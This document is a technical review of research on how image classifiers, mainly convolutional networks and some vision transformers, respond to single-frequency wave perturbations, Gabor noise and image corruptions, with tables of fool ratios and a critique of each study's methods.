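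The highest point on a heat map somewhat overstates the effect. With 128 images in a batch, an estimate of a true 80% fool ratio has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the highest of several hundred such estimates can easily be too high by more than that. The best frequencies reached nearly 90% and 99% on the heat maps for the two CIFAR datasets, but at most 82.3% and 95.8% when Tsuzuku and Sato evaluated the chosen waves separately, so the separate figures are the better ones to use.

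### Results on small images

For the small-image tests, Tsuzuku and Sato trained four kinds of convolutional network on each of five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. LeNet is a small early design, and VGG is a plain stack of 3 by 3 convolutions. WideResNet has skip connections and unusually many channels. In DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. For each network and dataset, they compared the wave at the most harmful frequency in the heat map with uniform random noise of the same maximum norm. The table gives the fool ratio in percent, first for noise and then for the wave.

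| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30/255 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 55.8 → 90.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30/255 | 5.4 → 12.5 | 11.4 → 48.1 | 8.3 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 56.9 |
| SVHN | 30/255 | 3.1 → 64.9 | 5.2 → 90.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 4.6 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 5.0 → 63.3 | 8.1 → 82.3 | 6.8 → 72.2 | 5.4 → 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10/255 | 13.0 → 83.4 | 26.4 → 93.7 | 25.9 → 95.8 | 22.5 → 72.3 |

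On CIFAR-10, the wave changed 9 to 13 times as many predictions as noise did. On CIFAR-100, it changed only 3 to 6 times as many, largely because noise changed more predictions there and the fool ratio can't go above 100%.

Tsuzuku and Sato describe the worst cases as close to random guessing, but the fool ratio alone can't show this. With ten equally common classes, a network would change 90% of its answers whether it guessed at random or gave every perturbed image the same answer. The second failure is what one would expect if the wave pushed every image towards one class.

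MNIST is the exception, since no wave had much effect on three of the four networks. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that the dataset is so easy and uniform that the networks learn the true signal. Clipping may also be a reason, because it removes about half of a wave on a black background. I expect this matters less, since Fashion-MNIST pictures also have black backgrounds and the wave still changed 83.7% of VGG's predictions there.

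Two other cells look like faults in the networks themselves. Plain noise changed 55.8% of the WideResNet's answers on MNIST but few of the other three networks' answers. On SVHN, neither noise nor the wave changed any of VGG's answers, to one decimal place, although the same design was among the worst affected on CIFAR. A network that had failed to train and gave every image the same label would produce this result. Tsuzuku and Sato give no clean accuracies that could settle this, and their list of training settings leaves out the small-image VGG. Both values also appear in the version they published in 2019. Excluding MNIST and VGG on SVHN, the wave changed more answers than noise did in all 15 remaining cases, though the figures for LeNet on Fashion-MNIST were only 12.5% against 5.4%.

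### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato averaged the heat maps of four networks and used the frequency with the highest average. They applied the same wave to every image and every network, so their results probably understate what a wave tuned to one network could do. They also tested the sign of the wave and the optimised universal perturbations released by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

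| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
| Sign of wave, 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Sign of wave, 20/255 | 74.1 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| Optimised universal perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |

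At 10/255, the wave's fool ratio was between 66% and 78% of that of the best optimised perturbation. This is impressive for a pattern with only two adjustable numbers, but the comparison favours the wave, because Tsuzuku and Sato trained their own networks and the optimised perturbations came from other networks. On the networks for which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed them, such perturbations could change over 80% of predictions, so a wave is a good universal perturbation but not the best one.

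Increasing a perturbation's norm does little by itself if the increase is in directions the network is not sensitive to. Taking the sign of the wave raises its Euclidean norm by 41%. Doing so raised the fool ratio considerably on GoogLeNet, but changed it by less than 4 points on the other three networks and slightly lowered it on two of them at 20/255.

### Is random noise a fair control?

A wave has a somewhat larger Euclidean norm than uniform noise with the same maximum norm, but the ImageNet results show that this can't explain the gap. The wave at 10/255 changed 2.2 to 2.5 times as many predictions as noise at 20/255, even though its Euclidean norm was smaller (10.8 versus 17.6).

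Tsuzuku and Sato's comparison could also favor waves because they searched for the best wave but not for the best noise pattern, though a noise search would have gained very little. Random noise patterns are about equally effective. In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019), the middle half of 1,000 such patterns had fool ratios between 20.8% and 21.3% on VGG-19.

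The table also gives a crude estimate of how strong noise must be to match the wave's fool ratio. Doubling the noise from 10/255 to 20/255 raised the fool ratio by 7 to 8 points. If the increase stayed linear, noise would need a strength of roughly 50/255 to match the wave at 10/255, and its Euclidean norm would be about four times the wave's. The increase may well not stay linear that far, so the true factor could be quite different. But a factor of four is modest, since even a single 3 by 3 layer on a colour image could in principle amplify a wave that much more than noise.

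### Changing one pixel

As a second comparison, Tsuzuku and Sato turned one pixel at a time white and measured the fool ratio for each position. The ratio was almost 0% in every setting.

The fairness of this test depends on the dataset. On CIFAR images, the two perturbations are similar in size. The wave has a Euclidean norm of about 1.5, while turning a black pixel white has a norm of 1.7 and turning a mid-grey pixel white has a norm of 0.87. The wave is slightly larger than the change to a typical pixel, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap between almost 0% and 50–96%.

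The wave is much larger on the other datasets. Its norm on SVHN is 4.6, nearly three times the most that a single pixel can contribute. On ImageNet, where the heat maps use 20/255, its norm is about 21, twelve times the single-pixel maximum. Perturbations this much larger should do more damage anyway, so only the CIFAR results are good evidence for or against the theory.

Comparing waves with noise isolates the effect of frequency much better than comparing them with single pixels. A wave differs from a single pixel both in having one frequency and in covering the whole image, so either property could explain a difference in how the network responds. Noise covers the whole image, as a wave does.

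### Fully connected networks

If shared weights cause the sensitivity, a network without them should lack it. Tsuzuku and Sato trained a fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron) with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and drew the same heat maps. In most cases it had no sensitive spots like those of the convolutional networks, and it was more robust to waves overall.

They show this result only as pictures, without fool ratios. They also don't report how noise affects the perceptron, which makes the result hard to interpret. If noise changed the perceptron's predictions but waves didn't, that would be strong evidence for the theory. If neither did, the perceptron might just have large margins compared with its weights, and we could conclude little about shared weights from its insensitivity to waves.

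The perceptron also differs from most of the convolutional networks in depth, normalisation and probably accuracy. LeNet is the closest match because it is also small, and Tsuzuku and Sato trained it for the same 50 epochs with the same learning rates. The most effective wave changed 63.3% of LeNet's predictions on CIFAR-10, so the effect doesn't require great depth. A cleaner experiment would compare two networks with the same layers and similar accuracy, one with filters shared across positions and the other with separate filters at each position.

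### More waves work than a linear network would allow

Because waves of different frequencies are at right angles, Tsuzuku and Sato conclude from the small-image heat maps that there are hundreds of independent directions to which networks are sensitive on most images. The number of sensitive points on a map may not equal the number of directions, since each real wave appears at two points but also has a sine and a cosine version, and they tested only one position of the stripes per frequency.

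Hundreds of harmful frequencies are good evidence for the sensitivity, but so many are hard to explain with a purely linear account. The WideResNet in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) shrinks a 32 by 32 image to an 8 by 8 feature map with strided convolutions, then averages over all positions. If the layers were linear and the padding circular, a wave could affect the label only if its number of cycles were a multiple of 8 in both directions, which is true of 16 of the 1,024 frequencies.

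The linear version of DenseNet would be even less sensitive. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes a design for small images that shrinks feature maps by averaging 2 by 2 blocks. This removes the other 15 frequencies before they can merge with frequency zero, so only a uniform change in brightness or colour would reach the output. Most of the harmful waves must therefore affect the label through the activation functions, perhaps with some contribution from zero padding.

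Tsuzuku and Sato's tables don't compare the effects of adding and subtracting a wave, so they don't show whether the network's response is linear or one-sided, as ReLU can make it.

### Does max pooling protect a network?

Tsuzuku and Sato note that LeNet and DenseNet resisted waves better than the other two networks, and they attribute this to max pooling, which their propositions don't cover. They argue that it adds nonlinearity and mixes frequencies. The designs of the networks don't support this:

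| Network | Max-pooling layers | Wave, CIFAR-10 | Wave, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, small-image version | none | 50.7 | 72.3 |
| LeNet | some, according to Tsuzuku and Sato | 63.3 | 83.4 |
| VGG, original design | five | 72.2 | 95.8 |
| WideResNet | none | 82.3 | 93.7 |

The most resistant network has no max-pooling layers in its version for small images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) gives VGG five max-pooling layers, and VGG had the highest fool ratio on CIFAR-100. Tsuzuku and Sato don't describe their small-image VGG in detail, so it might have differed from the original. But VGG16 was also the most sensitive of the four networks on ImageNet, and the ImageNet version of DenseNet has only one max-pooling layer.

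There is also no clear theoretical reason to expect max pooling to protect a network. Max pooling mixes frequencies, which can weaken a wave, but it can also help fine stripes influence the predicted label. The results can't show that max pooling is harmful either, because they cover only four designs that differ in many respects.

### Perturbations that don't start from waves

The single Fourier attack can only ever find waves, so it matters whether methods that search more freely end up with similar patterns. Khrulkov and Oseledets tried one such method in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). They looked for the perturbation $s$ that changes the values in one chosen hidden layer $f_i$ the most. For small perturbations, this change is approximately

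$$\|f_i(x) - f_i(x+s)\|_p \approx \|J_i(x)\, s\|_p,$$

where $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's values with respect to the image. The best $s$ of a fixed size is a generalised singular vector of that matrix. This is the same idea as in Tsuzuku and Sato's propositions, but it uses the trained network with its activation functions and doesn't assume that the answer is a wave.

This method produced strong universal perturbations from less than 0.15% of the dataset. They transferred well to other networks, in some cases fooling them more often than perturbations made for those networks did. These results fill a gap in the linear theory, which is about disturbed features and doesn't guarantee that the label changes. Co and colleagues also point out that the perturbations for early layers look like regular, locally striped textures, which fits the prediction, although this is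 a judgement by eye.

Tsuzuku and Sato made a similar comparison by plotting the spectra of gradient-sign perturbations for their own networks and of universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed for six networks. The gradient-sign perturbations were concentrated almost entirely at the frequencies that the heat maps had marked as harmful, and the universal perturbations showed a similar tendency. This comparison, too, was only visual, and they did not measure the overlap.

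### Gabor noise

Co and colleagues provide independent evidence with a pattern that is only locally a wave. A Gabor kernel is a small striped patch that fades out towards its edges:

$$g(x,y) = e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)} \cos\left[2\pi f\,(x\cos\omega + y\sin\omega)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly it fades, $f$ is the frequency of the stripes and $\omega$ is their direction. Gabor noise places copies of this patch at random points and adds them up. Co and colleagues gave all copies the same direction and stripe width, so each pattern consists mostly of frequencies close to one value, but the stripes don't line up across the whole image.

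They drew 1,000 such patterns with random settings, without searching for harmful ones, and added each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing values by at most 12 brightness levels. As a control, they used noise that changes every value by either +12 or −12. This is a stricter control than Tsuzuku and Sato's uniform noise because it has the largest Euclidean norm possible for that maximum norm.

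| Network | Gabor noise, median | Gabor noise, middle half | Random noise, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 32.8–36.9% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 44.3–50.1% | 25.8% |
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 49.3–61.5% | 21.0% |

A randomly chosen Gabor pattern changed about two to three times as many labels as noise that was at least as large. The patterns also transferred across networks. The ten that worked best on VGG-19 changed 69.7–71.4% of its predictions, and all ten were also in the top quarter of patterns for the other two networks.

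The effect varied widely across photographs. On VGG-19, a quarter of them changed label under at least 90% of the patterns, and another quarter under at most 18.4%. A fool ratio of 55% is therefore an average over some photographs that change label under almost any pattern, presumably because they were already close to a decision boundary, and others that rarely do.

Co and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the filters that networks learn in their early layers, many of which resemble Gabor kernels, while Tsuzuku and Sato explain it from the structure of convolution. The two explanations are compatible because convolution makes waves the candidate directions of sensitivity for any weights, and a filter shaped like a Gabor kernel has its largest gain near the frequency of its own stripes. Gabor noise fools networks without containing a single wave across the whole image, as one would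 expect if networks respond similarly to neighbouring frequencies.

Structured patterns other than single-frequency stripes also fool networks. In an earlier and larger study, *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) also tested Perlin noise, a texture from computer graphics. They passed it through a sine function to create winding bands that run in many directions at once. Across five ImageNet networks, random patterns of both kinds fooled the networks on more than half of the images on average, and the best single patterns fooled them on up to 90%. The harmful directions therefore include many mixtures of waves, and waves are best seen as a convenient way to find some of these directions.

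### Tests on newer models

The controlled comparisons with noise, pixels and perceptrons date from 2018 and 2019. Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses single-frequency or band-limited perturbations, but mostly for other purposes. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, for example, uses single-frequency waves on CIFAR-10 images to compare a ResNet-18 with versions pruned of most of their weights. It reports the percentage by which pruning increased the error at each frequency, averaged over all frequencies. This average doesn't show whether waves do more damage than other perturbations.

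Similar tests now cover models that aren't purely convolutional. *FastDINOv2* (2025) compares heat maps for two versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Changing the training schedule lowered the error at some frequencies and raised it at others. So uneven sensitivity isn't unique to convolutional networks, and it doesn't by itself show that convolution is the cause.

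*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) controls better for the size of the distortion. It tests language models that accept images, using random noise restricted to one frequency band at a time and keeping the total distortion constant. For two models from the InternVL 3 family, accuracy fell most when the noise was in the band to which a separate test had found the model most sensitive. So in 2025 models too, equal amounts of noise can reduce accuracy by quite different amounts depending on their frequency.

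*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) gives less support to the idea that a few frequencies are special. Low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise caused similar instability in the vision-language models it tested. An attack that optimised a separate perturbation for each image succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high ones. However, these bands are very broad, and an optimised attack can combine many waves and adapt them to each image. Such attacks can therefore succeed equally often in two bands even if single waves within them differ greatly in how much damage they do.

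## Which frequencies do the most damage?

Middle-frequency waves do the most damage to ordinarily trained convolutional networks on ImageNet, as Tsuzuku and Sato reported in 2018. A year later, Yin and colleagues reported that such networks are highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. The two results mostly agree, but they seem to conflict because the groups used waves of different strengths and plotted different amounts of the spectrum.

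### A peak in the middle

Tsuzuku and Sato's ImageNet heat maps cover all frequencies, up to 112 cycles in each direction. The fool ratio peaked at intermediate frequencies, and the networks were fairly robust to the highest ones. Tsuzuku and Sato also describe the networks as sensitive to low and middle frequencies, so the harmful band probably starts not far above zero.

The spectra of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbations resemble these maps, although most of the perturbations were computed on different architectures. Only VGG16 and GoogLeNet were in both groups of networks, and Tsuzuku and Sato had trained their own versions of those two with extra normalisation layers. The similarity therefore can't come from one particular set of trained weights. It suggests that an optimiser free to choose any pattern ends up using the same part of the spectrum.

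On the smaller datasets, the location of the band and the spectra of the gradient-sign perturbations both varied. Tsuzuku and Sato present these spectra as evidence against the common belief that adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency.

### Every frequency except the lowest

Yin and colleagues were trying to explain why some training methods make networks more robust to noise but less robust to fog. They tested a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each frequency $(i,j)$, they took a real wave $U_{i,j}$ of Euclidean norm 1 and perturbed each image $X$ to

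$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $r$ is a random sign and $v$ sets the strength. They averaged the test error over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with $v = 4$, and over the entire ImageNet validation set with $v = 15.7$.

On CIFAR-10, they compared three networks:

- The ordinarily trained network had high error at all but the lowest frequencies.
- Gaussian noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, made the network much more robust at higher frequencies. It also made it somewhat less robust at the very lowest.
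- Adversarial training had the same two effects.

On ImageNet, the ordinarily trained network was again sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies in the map. Gaussian augmentation again improved robustness at higher frequencies but reduced it at low ones.

To check that this wasn't peculiar to single waves, Yin and colleagues also added random noise filtered to a band of frequencies, keeping its norm at 8 per colour channel regardless of the band's width. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two networks when the noise contained only the 3 by 3 block of lowest frequencies, but it did far worse than the other two when the noise contained only high frequencies.

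### Why the two sets of maps look different

Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet map stops at 31 of the 112 possible cycles in each direction, so it covers only 8% of all frequencies. A wave with 31 cycles across a 224-pixel image repeats about every seven pixels, while the finest possible stripes repeat every two, so the map's outer edge is still in the low-to-middle range. "All but the lowest frequencies" therefore means all but the lowest part of that 8%, which is compatible with a peak at middle frequencies.

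Yin and colleagues map the full ImageNet spectrum in their appendix, using much stronger waves, of norm 40. Test error is at least 95% in a large area around the centre of the map, where the low frequencies are. This suggests that the error is lower at the highest frequencies, as Tsuzuku and Sato found, although Yin and colleagues give no figure for those frequencies.

To compare strengths, we need to know what the norm applies to. Yin and colleagues define $U_{i,j}$ on a single grid of pixels and then perturb every colour channel, which makes $v$ the norm in each channel. They state this explicitly for the filtered noise. In the documentation for their code, *frequency analysis*, each wave is also a single height-by-width array with no colour axis. A per-channel norm is clearly the more natural reading for the heat maps, though this evidence doesn't strictly prove it.

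On that reading, their CIFAR-10 waves have the larger of the two possible amplitudes, about 45/255. On ImageNet, the amplitude is about 25/255 (or 15/255 if the norm covered all three channels). Either value is close to the 20/255 in Tsuzuku and Sato's maps, and the damage is similar. In Tsuzuku and Sato's test, one wave at 20/255 changed 68.5% of ResNet-50's predictions, so accuracy can't have been much above 30%. Yin and colleagues report that waves at the strength in their map can reduce accuracy to less than 30%.

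On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used waves at a strength of 45/255, four and a half times the 10/255 that Tsuzuku and Sato used. If the harm depends on a wave's amplitude multiplied by the network's gain at its frequency, the stronger wave needs only 22% of the gain to do as much harm. Frequencies that look mild on Tsuzuku and Sato's maps could therefore look very harmful on Yin and colleagues' map. The error also can't rise much further once the network is close to guessing, so strong waves flatten the differences between frequencies. This probably explains why Tsuzuku and Sato found distinct sensitive spots while Yin and colleagues found almost uniform sensitivity. Mapping the same network at both strengths would test this directly.

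Image size matters as well. The finest vertical stripes that fit on a CIFAR-10 image have 16 cycles, but on a 224-pixel image 16 cycles is a seventh of the maximum. The same number of cycles is therefore a high frequency on CIFAR-10 and a fairly low one on the larger image, and there is no reason to expect the worst frequency to sit at the same fraction of the maximum in both. Newer work hasn't necessarily tested this. Ueno and colleagues drew their 2026 heat maps on CIFAR-10 and left a systematic Fourier analysis on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, for the future.

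The stripes may also differ in colour. Tsuzuku and Sato's waves are always grey. If Yin and colleagues chose a random sign for each channel separately, theirs are grey only when all three signs match, which happens a quarter of the time. The two groups' maps then needn't agree exactly, even if the waves are equally strong.

### Noise, fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues used the heat maps to explain how ordinary image defects affect networks. They averaged the spectrum of the change made by each distortion in CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies distortions such as noise, blur and fog to the CIFAR-10 test images. Noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low ones. If Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training make networks depend more on low frequencies, they should improve accuracy on noisy images and lower it on images with fog or reduced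 contrast.

The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five levels of severity. The network with the low-pass filter received only frequencies up to 7 cycles, in both training and testing.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 82.3 | 90.0 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 93.7 | 92.3 | 79.1 | 57.0 | 71.9 |
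| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 77.0 | 72.6 |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4 | 74.5 | 89.3 | 69.2 | 81.9 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 88.4 | 95.3 | 94.6 |

The results of Gaussian augmentation fit the prediction well. It raised accuracy by 25 points on shot noise but lowered it by 25 points on contrast and 18 on fog. On ImageNet, it likewise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered it on contrast from 44.5% to 35.8% and on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

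The evidence on adversarial training is more mixed. The adversarially trained network was also 9 points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images. Contrast changes lowered its accuracy by 10 points from its clean accuracy, compared with 14 points for the ordinary network, so these averages don't show that adversarial training increased sensitivity to contrast. However, Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result in which adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. The effect on fog is clearer, since the adversarially trained network lost 15 points from its clean accuracy and the ordinary network lost 6.

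The low-pass network is a useful check because it can't respond to high frequencies. It lost accuracy on fog and contrast, as expected. But it gained only 7 points on shot noise, even though its filter removes 78% of the energy of noise spread evenly across frequencies. Gaussian augmentation gained more than three times as much, so it must do more than teach the network to ignore high frequencies.

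A test with artificial fog is harder for the frequency account to explain. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added "fog noise", random noise whose average strength at each frequency matches that of the benchmark's fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, which one would expect to help with fog, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe.

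Yin and colleagues suggest that low and high frequencies aren't symmetric. Photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies at little cost but can't do the same with low ones. Another possible reason is that an average spectrum leaves out how a distortion relates to the image underneath. Reducing contrast by a fraction $t$, for example, changes an image $x$ with mean brightness $\bar{x}$ by

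$$-t\,(x - \bar{x}),$$

which has the spectrum of the photograph itself. Contrast counts as a low-frequency distortion only because photographs are mostly low-frequency. What it really does is make every pattern in the image fainter, fine detail included. A network that has learned to disregard faint patterns, because in training they were usually noise, might do badly on such images whatever frequencies it relies on. Fog also hides content, while fog noise only adds to it.

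The trade-off between noise and fog can be avoided. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, did better than ordinary training in all five columns of the table, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast transformations. Its ImageNet heat map had the largest low-error region around the centre. But the AutoAugment network was still less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

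*FastDINOv2* tested related ideas on a vision transformer in 2025, using a 100-class version of ImageNet. Replacing random patches of the training images with noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%, and accuracy on fog and contrast also rose by about 2 points each. A separate change, training first on small images and then on full-size ones, raised accuracy on contrast from 51.5% to 55.2% but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 32.1% to 29.6%. The noise-patch result suggests that robustness to high frequencies doesn't always have to come at the expense of robustness to low ones.

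### Harm, attack spectra and use

Papers on this subject often treat three measurements as if they were the same:

- Harm is how many errors a wave of fixed size causes. Heat maps measure this.
- The attack spectrum is how an optimised perturbation divides its energy among frequencies.
- Use is how much a network relies on the content of a photograph at each frequency.

A classifier can rely mostly on low frequencies and still be more sensitive to high ones. Suppose an image contains only two waves, a low-frequency one of strength $a$ and a high-frequency one of strength $b$, and the classifier's score is $a + 2b$. In typical photographs, $a$ is about 10 and $b$ is about 1, so the low frequency supplies about 10 of the 12 points in the score. But adding one unit of the high-frequency wave changes the score twice as much as adding one unit of the low-frequency wave. The best attack of a given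 Euclidean norm therefore points along $(1,2)$ and has 80% of its energy at the high frequency.

In this example, the frequencies that do the most damage are also the strongest in the attack's spectrum, but the two can differ in a real network. An attack on one image can line its stripes up with that image's gradient, whereas a heat map is made by adding each wave in the same position to every image. An attack can also combine small contributions from thousands of frequencies, none of which would do much damage alone.

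### What optimised perturbations look like

Yin and colleagues measured the spectra of attacks made with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total perturbation within a size limit. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the successful perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies. For the adversarially trained network, they were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images.

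A perturbation with an even spectrum favours no frequency, but it looks strongly high-frequency compared with a photograph. Only 22% of the frequencies on a 32 by 32 grid have at most 7 cycles in both directions, so an even perturbation has 78% of its energy outside that range, where photographs have very little. This affects any plot that divides the spectrum of an adversarial image by the spectrum of the original. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* has such a plot, based on 1,000 images, and reports that the difference is concentrated at high frequencies, but an even perturbation would give the same result.

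Tsuzuku and Sato's gradient-sign perturbations concentrated in the sensitive spots rather than spreading evenly. Both groups tested a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference. The attack might explain it, since a single gradient step can produce a different perturbation than many steps. Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations aren't well defined, because they depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation.

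An attack's spectrum depends partly on the attack method, so it can't by itself show which frequencies a network is vulnerable to. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches in the internal space of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. Its perturbations are tightly concentrated near frequency zero, while the pixel attacks the paper compares it with have more energy at middle and high frequencies.

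The frequency spectrum of adversarial perturbations also does not show how robust a network is, because networks with similar spectra can have very different error rates under attack. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a linear classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise. When they attacked it with PGD on CIFAR-10, the perturbations had less high-frequency content than those for an ordinary network, much like those for an adversarially trained one. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than the ordinary network did, but it still needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness.

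Attackers can also use whatever frequencies a defence doesn't remove. Some proposed defences compress images as JPEG files to remove high-frequency perturbations. Yin and colleagues point out that the ordinary network isn't robust at any frequency except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker who searches among low frequencies should easily find errors.

### Which frequencies do networks use?

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images to find out how much information each frequency band contains. When they kept only the lowest frequencies, the images looked like simple blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. When they kept only high frequencies, accuracy was above 50%, even though the remaining patterns were too faint to see without amplification.

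Each network had adapted to its own filter, so these numbers measure what a network can learn from one band, not what an ordinary network relies on when it has the whole image. The bands are also highly redundant. A ResNet-50 that received only frequencies up to 22 cycles classified 70.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the full image. Another band alone gave over 50%, so neither band is strictly necessary.

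In *Dissecting the High Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello (2021) tested more directly which frequencies networks use. Abello divided the spectrum into bands according to how the images' energy is distributed and measured how important each band was to the network. Middle or high frequencies were disproportionately important across several datasets and networks. This doesn't conflict with Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that the highest frequencies do little harm as added waves, because Abello measured how much networks rely on the content already in the images.

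Some models are harmed by noise in the same frequency bands they rely on. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that removing a band from the images had effects corresponding to those of adding noise to it. In the vision-language models tested in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, by contrast, removing either low or high frequencies changed answers, so the answers did not depend on one band alone.

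### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation* offers the most direct recent comparison of architectures. It tested four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet) and three vision transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B) on CIFAR-10. The procedure was as follows:

1. Make an adversarial version of each test image with 20 steps of PGD, changing no value by more than 8/255.
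2. Apply the same low-pass filter to the original and the adversarial image, which removes every frequency beyond a chosen radius.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on both filtered images, and repeat with a larger radius.

For the convolutional networks, a narrow filter left almost no difference between original and adversarial images. As the radius grew, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to around 40% and then fell to 0%, while accuracy on the originals kept rising. The perturbation's low frequencies therefore contributed little to the attack, and most of the damage came from its middle and high frequencies.

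At low frequencies, the transformers were already 10 to 20 points more accurate on the original images than on the adversarial ones, and the gap then widened quickly. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation* concludes that attacks on convolutional networks work mainly through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), and with three other attacks.

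The size of the gap is a somewhat unreliable measure, though, because the filter damages both the image and the perturbation. If blurring leaves a network with only 20% accuracy on the original images, the gap can't be larger than 20 points, however harmful the low-frequency perturbation is. A transformer that stays more accurate on blurred images can show a larger gap, which could explain at least part of the difference between the architectures.

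Image size may also skew the comparison between transformers and convolutional networks. A 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR image contains only four 16-by-16 patches, so researchers usually enlarge CIFAR images for transformers like ViT-B/16. If the study enlarged them to 224 pixels before applying the filter, nearly all the original content would lie in the lowest seventh of the frequency range, and "low frequency" would mean something different for the two kinds of network.

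A second experiment in the same study avoids the problem of blur. Each test image combined the frequencies of the adversarial image inside a chosen radius with those of the original image outside it, or the reverse, so it had a full spectrum. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial image did most of the damage on an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies did most of it on an adversarially trained one. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' attack spectra and is better evidence than the filtering results, but the study reports the swap only for these two networks and not for the transformers.

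The swap also shows that a change in training can shift the effective part of an attack towards low frequencies even when the architecture stays the same. Transformers often differ from convolutional networks in their pretraining and data augmentation as well as in their layers, so any of these could cause the low-frequency pattern.

These results all come from perturbations optimised for individual images, so they don't establish that low-frequency waves do the most damage to transformers. They also don't justify the study's suggestion that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively protect a convolutional network. The perturbations were optimised without accounting for the filter, and even at the best filter radius the networks still misclassified about 60% of the adversarial images.

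## What makes a network sensitive to some frequencies and not to others?

Heat maps of trained networks show broad bands of harmful frequencies instead of isolated points. Small kernels help explain why the bands are broad, but the position of a band depends on the training data and on which of many possible solutions gradient descent finds.

### Small kernels respond smoothly

The four waves that Tsuzuku and Sato trained single 3 by 3 layers to amplify were (8,8), (8,16), (12,12) and (16,16), on 32 by 32 inputs. For the last of these, the checkerboard, one can calculate how quickly the response falls at neighbouring frequencies. If the weights have a fixed Euclidean norm, the single-channel kernel with the largest gain is a 3 by 3 piece of the checkerboard itself. For a wave that differs from the target by $\Delta$ cycles in one direction, the gain is

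$$\frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi\Delta/N)}{3}$$

times the maximum. On a 32-pixel image, it falls to half at 6.7 cycles from the target and reaches zero at 10.7. In general, such a kernel of width $k$ first reaches zero $N/k$ cycles from its target. A kernel as wide as the image can therefore single out one frequency, while a 3 by 3 kernel always responds to a wide band.

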